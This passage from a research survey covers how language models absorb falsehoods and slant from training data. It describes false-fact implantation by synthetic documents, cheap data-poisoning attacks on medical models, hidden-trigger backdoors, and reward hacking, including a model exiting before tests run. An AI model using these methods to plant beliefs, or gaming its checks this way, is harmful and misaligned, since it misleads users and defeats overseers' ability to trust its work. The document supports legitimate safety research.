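| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% | 49.3% |

When the errors were random, the largest of these models assigned the correct answer a probability of 59.0 percent, a real but modest preference. The pairwise test exaggerates this preference, since the same models ranked the correct answer above the printed error in 87.4 percent of pairs. Models of the same size trained on a second corpus, built differently, assigned the correct answer 59.4 percent.

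Small models assign some probability to answers that never occurred in training, and the formula counts all of it as false. Their low figures therefore don't show that they prefer errors, and could hide a weak preference for correct answers. On a related corpus with no errors, a model with 3.5 million parameters assigned the correct answer a probability of only 64.1 percent, compared with 99.7 percent for a model with 86 million. On the second corpus, the preference for correct answers was visible in models with 12 million parameters or more.

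When the false answers followed one false rule, no model in the table preferred the correct answer. The shares fell below 50 percent mostly because the false answers were slightly shorter, and models tend to give shorter strings more probability. Among answers of equal length, the shares were close to 50 percent. Larger models, from 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, had shares between 49.3 and 50.7 percent. This result is expected from the mirror-image atlas example, because a learner that sees two equally consistent systems equally often has no reason to choose the true one.

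The type of error also affected the answers the models wrote. On 500 test problems, 86-million-parameter models trained with random errors got 52.8 percent right, and those trained with the false rule got 35.5 percent. Some of this gap may have the same cause as the flaw in the pairwise test. If the probability assigned to false answers is spread over many of them, the correct answer can rank first without having become more probable.

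Krestnikov also tested ordinary prose, using 20,000 paragraphs from Wikipedia. A program replaced names consistently, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Models trained on an equal mix of original and altered paragraphs preferred the original in 45.9 to 48.7 percent of pairs. The pairwise test is fairer here because each paragraph has one false version. However, the altered paragraphs were longer, and Krestnikov could not fully correct for that.

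### Which errors a model absorbs

Krestnikov has withdrawn the claim, made in an earlier version of the study, that models reject a false system more strongly the more complicated it is. When the corpus used two false rules, picked at random for each problem, the correct answer won 79 percent of pairs, compared with 47 percent for one rule. But its share of the probability stayed at about 48 percent. The win rate rose because the second rule split the false probability between two answers. The correct answer's share did not rise in another experiment, which increased the number of constants that a single false rule had to store from 1 to 64. Krestnikov also withdrew the claim that the preference for correct answers appears at every model size, and the claim that models favour coherent errors over correct answers, which was an effect of answer length.

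Whether the model can predict the error seems to matter more. Krestnikov tested this with problems that had about 17.5 possible false answers each, and scored the models against that full set in every condition. The conditions differed only in how the false answer printed in the corpus was chosen. In one, the choice was random. In another, it depended on the last digit of one number in the problem, through a fixed table that a model can learn. At 474 million parameters, the correct answer's share was 54.9 percent in the random condition and 43.4 percent in the learnable one. In a third condition, the choice depended on all the numbers in the problem. This rule was just as regular, but the models never learned it, and the correct answer's share was 54.8 percent, almost the same as with random errors.

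A pattern in the errors therefore matters only if the learner can find it, so a more capable learner might absorb a subtle slant that a weaker one would treat as noise. The experiment doesn't directly show this, since the gap between the random and learnable conditions was about the same at 3.08 billion parameters as at 418 million.

The correct answer still had a 65.1 percent share when compared only with the rule's false answer, so a share of 43.4 percent doesn't mean that the model had adopted the false system. The models may have moved towards the false system or may just have become less confident in the correct answer, and the saved results aren't enough to tell which. The random and learnable corpora also did not contain the same problems.

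Models did favor the correct answer over one consistent false rule, which added a fixed number to the result of the first multiplication in each problem and left the rest of the working correct. They favored the correct answer 55.6 percent of the time at 86 million parameters and 62.6 percent at 3.5 million. Krestnikov has no explanation for this. The false step may have fitted badly with the ordinary arithmetic around it, as Yudkowsky's argument about connected facts would suggest.

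Another experiment hints at the same thing. Krestnikov took problems with coherent errors and added steps that checked the results against another area of mathematics. With these steps, the correct answer won 70.9 percent of pairs at 3.5 million parameters, up from 47.2 percent, and 60.5 percent at 86 million, up from 51.4 percent. This is the closest the study comes to testing whether connections between facts protect a learner. Krestnikov used only the pairwise test, however, so it's unclear how much of the improvement is real.

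### When false text is in the majority

Outside a laboratory, true and false accounts rarely appear equally often. When the errors follow one rule, the model tends to prefer whichever system is more common in its training text. When 60 percent of the solutions were false and 40 percent correct, a model with 3.5 million parameters preferred the false system in 72 percent of pairs. When 80 percent were false, it did so in 90 percent. These figures measure how often the model preferred the false answer, not how strongly, so they do not show that it exaggerated the majority view. A model that gave every false answer a probability of exactly 60 percent, matching the share of false solutions in the first mix, would prefer the false answer in every pair.

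Random errors are much less effective, even when they outnumber correct answers. When each problem had one correct solution and four different wrong ones, the 86-million-parameter models gave the correct answer 36.1 percent of the time, or 31.4 percent among answers of equal length. A model that reproduced the frequencies would have given it 20 percent of the time. A correct account can thus keep an advantage over scattered mistakes that outnumber it, but it loses to a consistent false account that is in the majority. The scattered mistakes are like eyewitnesses who each misremember a different detail of a protest, and the consistent false account is like officials who all repeat one false version.

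Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models. The largest models in the study were trained only on synthetic mathematics, and on less than half of their corpus. The preference for correct answers may depend on the design of the network. At about 415 million parameters, a newer design gave the correct answer 56.8 percent of the time against random errors, but an older one did so only 51.2 percent of the time. No one has run the experiment on subjects where real communities disagree about the facts.

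### Learning which source to trust

Krestnikov's main corpus doesn't indicate who wrote each solution. A model that could tell its sources apart might learn to discount the unreliable ones. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training produces this behaviour. Their main experiment starts from Pythia, a pretrained model with 2.8 billion parameters, and they repeated the test on a small model trained from scratch.

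They gave famous people made-up aliases, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra, and then trained the model in two stages. The first stage mixed definitions with questions and answers. Each definition linked an alias to a name and began with one of two tags, which were random six-character strings. Definitions with the first tag always agreed with the answers. For example, one would identify xyz as Cleopatra, and the answer to "What did xyz do?" would be "Queen". Definitions with the second tag always disagreed with the answers. One might identify abc as Socrates even though, according to the answers, abc lived in the United Kingdom.

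The second stage contained only definitions, all for new aliases and new people, some with each tag. With no questions in this stage, nothing rewarded the model for treating the tags differently. When later asked about the new aliases, the model answered more accurately if the definition had carried the reliable tag. The first stage had changed how much the model learned from definitions with each tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning, because the model learned something about how to learn without any algorithm designed for that purpose.

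The effect was small but held up over 20 runs. It became noticeable at a billion parameters and was stronger in larger models. The version trained from scratch used definitions of numbers instead of people and showed a weak but statistically clear effect. An image classifier also showed it. Evidently a model can start treating sources differently without having read human text about trustworthy sources.

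This learned trust can override evidence. In one variant, the tags were accurate for only 95 percent of the people, so the reliable source was sometimes wrong and the unreliable one sometimes right. The model absorbed false definitions from the reliable source more than true definitions from the unreliable one, even though it had trained on five answers about each person, which should usually have been enough to expose a wrong definition.

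Some of the results are hard to interpret. When the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias, definitions with a new tag did better than those with the reliable tag. Perhaps the model had mainly learned to discount the bad source. But when the researchers merged the two training stages, the reliable tag did better than the new one. The effect on these direct questions also disappeared when the definition put the person's name before the alias.

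The mechanism is uncertain too. Each training example changes the weights in some direction. For definitions with the reliable tag, that direction was closer to the one that would improve answers about the same person, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues do not know why. In their standard setup, a probe of the model's activations could not identify which tag had accompanied an alias, so the model probably doesn't retrieve the source when it answers. If so, later evidence that a source was dishonest would not help the model find and revise what it had learned from that source.

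*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) offers an interpretation in which the model infers that a source is reliable because that best explains why the source's statements match the other documents. It is less clear whether models make such inferences about realistic documents. *Believe It or Not* (2025) implanted false facts by fine-tuning and found that making the documents look more or less credible had little effect. Source labels might work better if they were present throughout pretraining, a remedy that *The SMeL Test* (2025) describes as promising. The order in which a model learned things could be another cue. *Fresh in memory* (2025) found that a simple readout of a model's activations reveals this order, and raises the question of whether a model could use it to detect implanted facts.

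### Truthfulness as a persona

Ordinary text isn't labeled for reliability, but its style and subject matter may indicate how reliable it is. In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) proposed that truthful writers have features in common, such as a formal tone and agreement on certain facts. A model that learns to predict text would then group these writers into a "persona". Given a new passage, it would infer which persona the writer belongs to and continue the text as that persona would.

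Joshi and colleagues first present evidence from Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Fine-tuning on true answers raised the proportion of truthful answers from 39 to 74 percent, even though the test questions had no factual connection to the training questions. Fine-tuning on false answers lowered it to 10 percent, and training on ordinary trivia brought no improvement. They conclude that fine-tuning brought out a truthful persona that the model already had.

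The evidence for improvement is weaker than it looks from those numbers. On a second set of misconceptions, training on true answers raised the score only from 54 to 59 percent, which is within the margin of error. Joshi and colleagues also note that "no" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA, so a model can score better just by saying "no" more often.

To study where personas come from, researchers trained a small transformer from scratch on equations, each beginning with a token that identified the invented agent who wrote it. Every operator had two possible meanings, such as addition and subtraction, and the researchers chose at random which one counted as true. In one corpus, two agents were nearly always truthful about all four operators and a third was nearly always untruthful. In the other corpus, each of the three agents was truthful about only two operators, with little overlap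 between agents. Both corpora also included new agents who used only three of the operators, and the researchers tested how the model predicted these agents would use the fourth.

With the corpus that had consistent groups, the model predicted that an agent who had been truthful about three operators would be truthful about the fourth, and that an untruthful agent would be untruthful about it. With the other corpus, its predictions did not follow this pattern. It even predicted false answers from the most truthful new agent, because the most similar original agent was wrong about the fourth operator.

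The model had learned which agents behave alike. The researchers decided at random which meanings were true, so nothing in the equations showed which group was right. A model would form a persona just as easily from a political faction whose members share a style and a set of false beliefs. If the sources that are most accurate about chemistry share a mistake about history, a model that groups them will predict the same mistake from other writers who sound like chemists.

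Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) tested a version of the persona account without stylistic cues in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*. They trained small transformers on pairs of unrelated statements that were either both true or both false. A network that recognises a false first statement can predict the second one better. This can reduce its prediction loss by up to one bit per pair if half the pairs are false, but only by about 0.08 bits if 1 percent are.

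Even when only 1 percent of the pairs were false, the network learned to distinguish true statements from false ones. It memorised the true facts within its first 1,000 batches of training examples, but its internal activity began to separate true statements from false ones only after about 7,500. From then on, a false first statement made the network less confident of the true answer in the second. The separation appeared later when one pair in a thousand was false, and did not appear when none were.

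This result offers limited reassurance for two reasons. First, the false statements were random, which is the easy case in Krestnikov's experiments, and the "true" statement was the one that appeared most often for its subject, so a falsehood repeated often enough would have counted as true. Second, the network used its ability to recognise falsehood to predict more of it. Ravfogel and colleagues found the same tendency in Llama 3 8B, a full-sized language model. The correct ending of a statement was 4.55 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones. This is the right response for a system trained to continue documents if false claims tend to occur together.

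The evidence that false statements tend to appear together is weak. In a collection of 2,913 news articles, two events mentioned in the same article were both labelled "certainly false" about twice as often as chance would predict. But the label covers events that an article presents as not having happened, so if an article accurately reported that a bridge did not collapse, the collapse would be labelled "certainly false".

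Fine-tuning experiments give the persona account some further support. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that emergent misalignment arises when training on incorrect answers in one narrow field strengthens internal features that correspond to malicious characters. Training on a small amount of harmless data reversed it. But a model can take on a character without much change in what it represents as true. Sturgeon and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B to play a historical character, using a more thorough method than ordinary fine-tuning. The model then defended the character's false beliefs in 62 percent of challenges, but its internal truth score for those beliefs rose by only 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1.

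A truthful persona might also track what sounds true instead of what is true. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this on copies of OLMo3, an open language model, saved at many points in its pretraining. They gave each copy examples of obvious truths and falsehoods, then asked it about popular misconceptions and surprising truths, such as the fact that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. Over the course of pretraining, the model switched back and forth between judging by truth and judging by plausibility, with no steady improvement.

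Such switches can be abrupt. In a related test, the model had to solve sums after seeing examples whose answers happened to run 1, 2, 3. The 32-billion-parameter version got 81 percent right after 2.17 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training, none right after 2.19 trillion, and 82 percent right after 2.21 trillion, while its scores on standard benchmarks stayed stable. Wen and colleagues suggest that general methods and shallow shortcuts compete for limited capacity, and that the most recent training data may determine which the model uses. Averaging the weights of five saved copies reduced the swings on the sums test but did not remove them.

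## Implanting false facts in a trained model

A model trained from scratch has no earlier learning to conflict with the first false rule in its training data, whereas a finished model has already learned the boiling point of water and the results of most elections, so a later falsehood has to displace something. If connected facts make one another harder to change, as Yudkowsky argues, training a finished model on falsehoods should work badly, and worse the more facts the model has learned.

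*Believe It or Not*, by Stewart Slocum and colleagues, is the most thorough test of this idea. They implanted 24 false claims, usually one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta already trained as a chat assistant.

### Writing a world where the claim is true

Their main method, synthetic document fine-tuning, starts with a several-paragraph account of a world in which the claim is true. A bare claim would leave too many questions unanswered. For example, if gravity weakened with the cube of distance instead of the square, a planet nudged out of a circular orbit would spiral into its star or away from it, so a reader would want to know why the Earth still has regular years. The account can supply a reason, which its author works out in advance rather than improvising as Yudkowsky's liar has to.

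A language model then lists kinds of document that might mention the claim, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. It generates ideas for specific documents of each kind, then writes and revises them. This produces 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each and costs roughly $80. The researchers mix these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and train Llama to predict the text, as in pretraining.

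Every generated document begins with the same tag, which the model is not trained to predict. Without the tag and the web pages, models bring up the implanted claim where it doesn't belong. For example, a model that has learned a false story about the drug Relyvrio may mention it when someone asks about careers in health policy.

Slocum and colleagues compared this with two simpler methods. The first puts the claim in the prompt. Claude, a model made by Anthropic, wrote 20 persuasive sets of instructions, and the researchers kept the most effective. The second, AlphaEdit, changes the weights directly. It treats part of the network as a store of associations, finds the layer that links cake baking with 350°F, and calculates a change that links it with 450°F while leaving a sample of other facts undisturbed. AlphaEdit handles only short statements, so the researchers broke each account into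 single sentences.

### Testing belief depth with a cake recipe

Belief depth covers how far a claim generalises, whether it survives challenge, and whether the model represents it internally the way it represents real knowledge. One of the 24 claims was that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F, a hundred degrees hotter than usual.

To test whether the false fact generalized, the researchers set tasks that depend on the baking temperature without stating it. They asked for smart-oven code, for which the model had to choose a temperature, and for advice on heat safety in commercial kitchens. They also asked for a rough estimate of bakeries' maintenance budgets, which depend on how quickly ovens wear out and therefore on how hot they run. Claude judged whether each answer fitted the true temperature or the false one.

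On most claims, both the prompted and the document-trained models answered as if the falsehood were true, even when the question was several reasoning steps away from it. AlphaEdit mostly failed, often changing one consequence of a claim but not the others. The scores leave out ambiguous answers, so a model that gave ambiguous answers to most questions and answered the rest as if the falsehood were true would still score high.

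The prompted models abandoned the false facts when challenged. In August 2022, Kansas voters rejected an amendment that would have removed abortion protections from the state constitution. In the implanted story, the amendment passed by 52 to 48 percent. The researchers told each model that its training had just included something false and instructed it to answer from common sense and first principles. The prompted model then said that voters had defeated the amendment, but the document-trained model repeated the false result and attributed it to "verified information".

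A second language model then argued against the claims for four turns. The document-trained model defended the Kansas result throughout, citing details from the invented account such as high turnout in rural counties. But its opponent argued poorly. In the published exchange, it questioned how so narrow a win could have such quick legal effects but never stated that the amendment had failed. In a separate test, the researchers pointed to outside facts that contradicted the implanted claims, and the models usually gave vague explanations that accepted both.

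Slocum and colleagues tested whether the model was only pretending to believe the false claim by devising situations in which a wrong answer would cause real harm. A model instructed to pretend that a claim was true often stopped pretending in these situations. The document-trained models kept to the claim much more often than the instructed model did when it was a subtle technical falsehood or a false account of past events.

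More reasoning made little difference. The researchers implanted six false claims in Qwen3-32B, which can reason at length before it answers, and asked it to examine its knowledge for contradictions. They varied the number of reasoning steps, the depth of analysis and the amount of text. No method consistently weakened the false beliefs, and the model changed its position partway through its reasoning in at most 10 percent of cases. In one answer about cakes, it noted that 350°F was common advice but still chose the implanted figure of 450°F.

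These tests stopped at 1,200 tokens, or about two pages, because Qwen began to repeat itself after that. Slocum and colleagues suggest that training in reasoning has given models little practice in questioning what they firmly believe, and that future training might change this.

### What the probes detect

To test the third part of belief depth, the researchers trained a probe on ordinary true and false statements and applied it to the implanted claims. In most subjects, it classified the false claim as true and the real fact as false. It did the same for the prompted models, even though they abandoned the claims under pressure. This probe therefore can't distinguish a lasting belief from a temporary effect of the prompt.

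In a stricter test, the researchers looked for any simple difference between implanted falsehoods and truths. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model, on 20 false claims and 20 true ones, using generated documents for both. They also included 20 subjects they had not trained it on. Then they trained probes on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested them on the one left out. Because the model had also learned some true claims from generated documents, a probe could not succeed just by recognising material from such documents.

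The stricter probes detected most of the false claims but missed the most plausible ones. Even when they detect a claim, the model may still treat it as true. The generated documents used words such as "surprising" far more often than ordinary web pages do, and one probe relied partly on internal features that respond to what is normal or conventional, so it may have been detecting the documents' style.

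### How plausibility affects implantation

Slocum and colleagues sorted their claims into four classes, and the results differ sharply between them.

| Class of claim | Example | Under challenge | Stricter probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Mostly holds | Misses all five |
| Earlier events | The golfer Dustin Johnson refused to join the LIV tour in 2022 | Mostly holds | Misses three of five |
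| Subtle technical falsehoods | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly holds | Catches them |
| Egregious falsehoods | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law | Often fails | Catches them |

The first class provides little evidence about whether old knowledge protects a model, because the model had no knowledge of these events. The model also tended to favour the false versions before it was trained on them. The researchers chose surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad government in Syria, so false stories in which those events never happened sounded more likely.

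The results for the other classes suggest that a model's earlier training protects it mainly against claims it treats as absurd. Before implanting the claims, the researchers asked the model to choose between the true and false versions of each one. On most measures, the probability it gave to the false version accounted for about 60 percent of the variation in how well the implanting worked. The model's ratings of each claim's plausibility, on a scale from 1 to 10, predicted much less.

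This is bad news for resisting political falsehoods. One egregious claim was that Western intelligence agencies had invented the Berlin Wall, and few propagandists need a lie that large. The Kansas story misstated the result of a real vote, and another story claimed that Estonia's government had collapsed over military aid to Ukraine. Both contradict the record but fit with how the world generally works, and both belong to a class of false claims that held up well under challenge.

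Slocum and colleagues implanted six false claims in models with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters, and belief in the claims was at least as strong in the larger models as in the smaller ones. The method also worked very well on GPT-4.1, the most capable model they tested, although they had to train it on generated chats instead of documents. A larger model has more knowledge that contradicts a false claim, but it probably also learns more from each false document, and in these experiments the extra knowledge did not make up for the faster learning.

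### Using a law and calling it false

The model trained on the inverse-cube law used it to solve physics problems. But when the researchers showed it a passage asserting the law and asked what was false, it could identify the law as the error. Telling a model that a different model had written such a passage sometimes made it better at finding the error.

The model evidently still had both laws, and the form of the question influenced which one it used. A request for a calculation resembles the training documents, in which the cube law is simply how gravity works. A request to find an error implies that something is wrong, and the model can identify it from the physics it learned earlier. This resembles the learner that says 222 + 222 = 555 but keeps correct arithmetic for other purposes. But the training also affected the model's estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around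 other stars, so the falsehood was not completely isolated.

The cake claim is also in the egregious class, because the full version has bakers using frozen butter and adding vinegar and boiling water to every batter. When Slocum and colleagues showed models the full true and false accounts for claims in this class side by side and asked which was more likely, the models rarely chose the false one. Such a model would seem to believe the cube law if it were tested only with physics problems, but not if it were tested only with side-by-side comparisons.

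### Consistency matters more than credibility

Slocum and colleagues tested what makes the documents effective by starting with a poor set and having Claude improve one feature at a time. Some of the original documents contradicted the account, others barely mentioned the claim, and some contained unfilled placeholders such as "[Name Here]". Making the documents consistent with the account and stating the claim more directly both helped a great deal. Making the documents more realistic mattered much less. Krestnikov's small models also absorbed false answers much more readily when the answers followed a single rule.

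Training on 40,000 paraphrases of a single account was enough to make a model give the false answer to a direct question. The model was much more likely to use the false claim in other reasoning when it was trained on the same number of documents of many different kinds. Such variety is hard to maintain in generated text. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, reports in *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* (2026) that it found 439,000 mentions of an invented "Sarah Chen" in its documents.

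Credentials had almost no effect on belief, whether the documents cited well-known people and institutions, invented ones or none at all. Replacing technical language with everyday words weakened belief somewhat, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause is unclear. Krasheninnikov's models learned to trust one source over another from tags that had a record of being right or wrong within the training data, while a famous name in a generated document has no such record.

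Explicit warnings in the training documents weakened Llama's belief only in the egregious claims, even though it could identify such documents as untrustworthy when asked about them. In one experiment, every document opened with a statement that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. In another, the warning also listed which parts were false. Training Llama beforehand on descriptions of synthetic document fine-tuning made no difference.

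One kind of label did work, which was an instruction to pretend that a false account was true. The researchers trained a model on chats containing this instruction, and once they removed it, the model no longer asserted the claims. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the training had changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary answers. In any case, the model could evidently recognise a document as unreliable and still learn just as much from it.

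### When a new fact spills into other answers

Training a model on a false fact can also change its answers to logically unrelated questions. *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) describes a model that learned a false date for the arrival of mammals on Earth, 79 million years ago. It then used the number 79 for the running speed of mammals, the distance they travelled and their DNA content. Facts that conflicted with what a model already knew had this effect more than mundane facts or randomly jumbled ones.

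*How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025) measured the spread of 1,320 strange texts, each containing a key word. Of the many text properties it compared before training, the probability the model gave the key word best predicted the later spread. Prior knowledge therefore helps determine where a falsehood will show up, as well as whether the model will keep repeating it when challenged. Counting false answers to direct questions does not measure this spread.

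### A belief that does not guide later learning

An implanted belief can pass the usual tests and still differ from ordinary knowledge. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) examined how such a belief affected what a model learned next, using the case of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. For example, a model can write a program that exits before the tests that would expose its errors have run. Learning to reward hack can cause emergent misalignment, in which the bad behaviour spreads beyond programming.

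A model that learns to reward hack can also become more malicious in other situations. Telling it in the training prompt that reward hacking is acceptable in this case can prevent that, although it still learns to cheat. Jose and Stastny tested whether an implanted belief would have the same effect. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. Then they gave it 103 programming problems with faulty tests and rewarded it for passing the tests.

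By the usual measures, the model had adopted the belief. It described reward hacking favorably, applied the idea to related tasks and defended it in debate. After it learned to cheat, however, it became more misaligned than models that had not been trained on the documents. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across separate training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other models. Part of the gap existed before the model learned to cheat, because the documents alone had made it behave worse in one of the tests. The gap remained when Jose and Stastny excluded that test.

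Jose and Stastny also tried linking reward hacking to particular ethical stances, which the model did not already associate with it. This time, the models that learned to cheat did show those stances. They conclude that document training can add an association more reliably than it can replace one. The old link between cheating and bad character seems to have persisted despite the new opinion. But whether reward hacking is acceptable is partly a question of values, so the result may not apply to a factual belief, such as one about cakes.

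Apollo Research found a more ordinary form of shallowness, in which its models often recalled implanted facts when asked but did not use them in tasks. For example, a document about regulators' general preference for defensive programming might have no effect when the model rewrites a particular program. Apollo got better results by writing documents closer to the task and by leaving out the tag and the web pages. Slocum's team had added both to stop the model from raising the claim everywhere, so whether the same method can make a claim too prominent or not prominent enough depends on the purpose.

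### How much false text it takes

In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, models typically began to accept a claim after between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or about 1 to 5 million tokens. Less plausible claims needed more text and more variety. One egregious claim was that programmers commonly write "ignore below" in their code to make reviewers skip a section. Belief in it fell from 80 to 50 percent when the researchers repeated 2,000 documents instead of using 40,000 different ones. For the more plausible claims, repeating documents worked about as well as using new ones.

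The documents in these experiments made up half of the training text, a share that an outsider could never plant in a pretraining collection. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber, Yang and colleagues, 2025) simulated an attack on The Pile, a widely used collection of training text. Replacing only 0.001 percent of the tokens with medical misinformation made the resulting models more likely to repeat medical errors. Standard medical benchmarks did not reveal the damage.

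The effect at this dose was modest. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a 2025 review, reports a 4.8 percent increase in harmful answers. According to TechSpot, the models also produced more harmful content on medical subjects that the false articles had not covered.

TechSpot also quotes an estimate that attacking Llama 2, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles costing less than $100 to generate. Those articles would make up 0.001 percent of the training data, or 20 million tokens, the same size as the corpus that Slocum and colleagues used for a single claim. The effects may not be equally strong, because the articles would be spread thinly through the whole of training, while Slocum and colleagues' corpus is concentrated at the end. Still, the estimate shows that cost is not much of an obstacle to this kind of attack.

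### Hidden triggers are different

Planted text can also give a model a hidden trigger, a phrase that sets off behaviour the model does not otherwise show. Smith and colleagues mention a model trained to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice. Such a model answers the same question correctly for Bob, so it may represent every fact correctly and have learned only a response to the name.

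An implanted belief should not depend on this kind of cue. Slocum and colleagues surrounded their questions with up to ten distracting clauses, and translated other questions into Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. The false answers persisted, even though all the training documents were in English. A trigger is also easier to train, since the model has to learn only one link between a cue and a response and can leave the rest of its knowledge unchanged. A small number of documents might therefore be enough to plant a trigger but far too few to change a belief.

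### From fine-tuning to pretraining

Fine-tuning of this kind is unusually one-sided. None of the 40,000 generated documents disputes the claim, and the web pages mixed in with them are general text that wasn't chosen to rebut it. In pretraining, a model would repeatedly train on both false and accurate accounts of a Kansas referendum. Krestnikov's results suggest that the ratio between the two would matter a great deal, but they come from models that learned mathematics from scratch. The fine-tuning experiments don't measure what happens when a model also keeps training on the true account.

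The order of training matters too. The model learns the implanted documents last, so their influence may come partly from being recent. A falsehood present from the beginning would lack this advantage, but it would also have no older belief to overcome. The training stages that normally follow pretraining could also weaken it. Jose and Stastny cite Korbak and colleagues (2026), who trained models on documents about good behaviour before the final stages and found that the effects often did not last. But a researcher who commented on Apollo's notes reports that Nemotron 3, a 120-billion-parameter model, acted on facts implanted before its chat training, with no loss of general ability.

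All 24 of Slocum's claims were also separate from one another, though each came with a detailed story. Slocum and colleagues caution that connected systems of belief, and beliefs about values, may behave differently. An ideology includes both, and its claims can support one another, unlike isolated claims such as a false baking temperature.

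## Training on ideological text and state media

Ideological text leaves out inconvenient facts and also teaches a model which terms to use and which issues to emphasise. Slant is harder to measure than a false fact because a fact-checker may find nothing in the text to correct. Researchers usually compare a model's answers before and after training, or in two languages, and judge which answer favours one side more. This can reveal a difference in slant, but not which answer is closer to the truth.

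### Fine-tuning on partisan answers

In *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) built a dataset of partisan answers called IdeoINST. They started with survey questions from Pew Research, an American polling organisation, and had OpenAI's GPT-4 write more in the same style to reach about 1,000 on each of six subjects. GPT-4 then wrote a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to each question, both under 100 words and without naming the political leaning. One right-leaning answer, for example, grants that racial inequality is important but puts individual responsibility and merit first, and makes no checkable factual claim.

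The researchers fine-tuned two models of the time, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B, on about 1,000 answers that all concerned one subject and all leaned the same way. They removed any question that touched on the other five subjects. GPT-4 then labelled each model's new answers as left, right or neutral. A model's score is the share of right-leaning answers minus the share of left-leaning ones, so it runs from −1 to +1. Training on right-leaning answers about race had these effects:

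| Subject of the test | GPT-3.5 before | GPT-3.5 after | Llama 2 before | Llama 2 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | −0.82 | +0.69 | −0.83 | +0.51 |
| Economy | −0.78 | +0.84 | −0.66 | +0.68 |
| Gender | −0.85 | +0.45 | −0.78 | +0.12 |
| Crime and guns | −0.11 | +0.83 | −0.06 | +0.39 |
| Immigration | −0.29 | +0.78 | −0.02 | +0.09 |
| Science | −0.52 | +0.35 | 0.00 | +0.16 |

After training on answers only about race, GPT-3.5 ended up further to the right on guns, immigration and the economy than on race. This is probably because Americans' opinions on these subjects are correlated. A model trained to predict text by Americans can use someone's view on race to predict what they will write about guns, much as Joshi's small transformer predicted an agent's fourth operator from the other three. If so, having learned these correlations helped the model's slant spread from race to the other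 subjects.

The spread was not perfectly regular. Right-leaning training on immigration moved Llama's answers about guns slightly to the left, from −0.06 to −0.25.

A much smaller set of a hundred answers about gender was also enough to shift Llama's answers on race and the economy in either direction. On immigration, where Llama began close to neutral, a hundred left-leaning answers moved it to about −0.7, while a hundred right-leaning ones had almost no effect. The model still shifted substantially when 1,000 partisan answers were mixed with 52,000 general-purpose examples, making up only about 2 percent of the training data.

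However, the test prompt told the models to give an answer reflecting "a distinct political ideology". The scores therefore measure which side a model takes when told to take one, and probably exaggerate how partisan its ordinary answers would be. GPT-4 labelled only 53 percent of the right-leaning training answers on race as right-leaning, but GPT-3.5 gave right-leaning answers about race 71 percent of the time after training on them.

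Chen and colleagues also used different questions, from an online political quiz, and a different grader, Claude 3 Sonnet. The direction of the effect was more consistent than its size. After right-leaning training on race, GPT-3.5 still shifted by 0.86, but Llama shifted by only 0.03.

None of these tests shows whether the models' factual beliefs had changed. A model that has learned to argue for gun rights may still give the same estimate of how many people guns kill each year. Chen and colleagues did not look for effects on factual beliefs or challenge the models' new opinions, as Slocum's team later did with implanted facts.

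### From reactions to the belief behind them

Partisan writing often leaves its premises unstated. A columnist who is sarcastic about every new regulation may never write that governments are incompetent, but readers can infer that the columnist thinks so. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether training a model on reactions alone gives it the belief that prompted them. They studied beliefs about the self instead of politics, which let them use an established theory to predict what else should change.

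Wu and colleagues drew on Aaron Beck's cognitive model, the basis of cognitive behavioural therapy. According to Beck, a core belief such as "I am incapable" shapes a person's immediate thoughts, what they notice, how they cope and how they explain events. Wu and colleagues chose three negative core beliefs (being worthless, unlovable or incapable) and their opposites. For each of the six beliefs, GPT-4o wrote about 343 brief reactions to the same everyday events, such as a late bus. At most 1.2 percent of the reactions used a word that named the belief.

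The researchers trained ten open models from three families, with between 1.7 billion and 70 billion parameters, on one belief at a time. They then gave each model a questionnaire written by clinicians, with 96 situations and six replies to each, one per belief. They counted the reply with the highest probability, adjusted for length, as the model's choice. Five of the questionnaire's eight parts covered topics that the training reactions did not, such as coping and explaining why something happened.

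On those five parts, every model chose the reply that matched the trained belief in 31 to 41 percent of situations, up from 16.7 percent before training. Training on neutral reactions to the same events did not produce this increase. Leaving out the test items that most resembled the training text changed the estimates by at most 2.2 percentage points.

Training shifted the models toward specific beliefs, not just toward a positive or negative tone. When they chose a reply with the same tone as their training, it matched the specific belief about half the time, compared with a third by chance. The exception was training on "unlovable", which increased choices of "worthless" more than choices of "unlovable".

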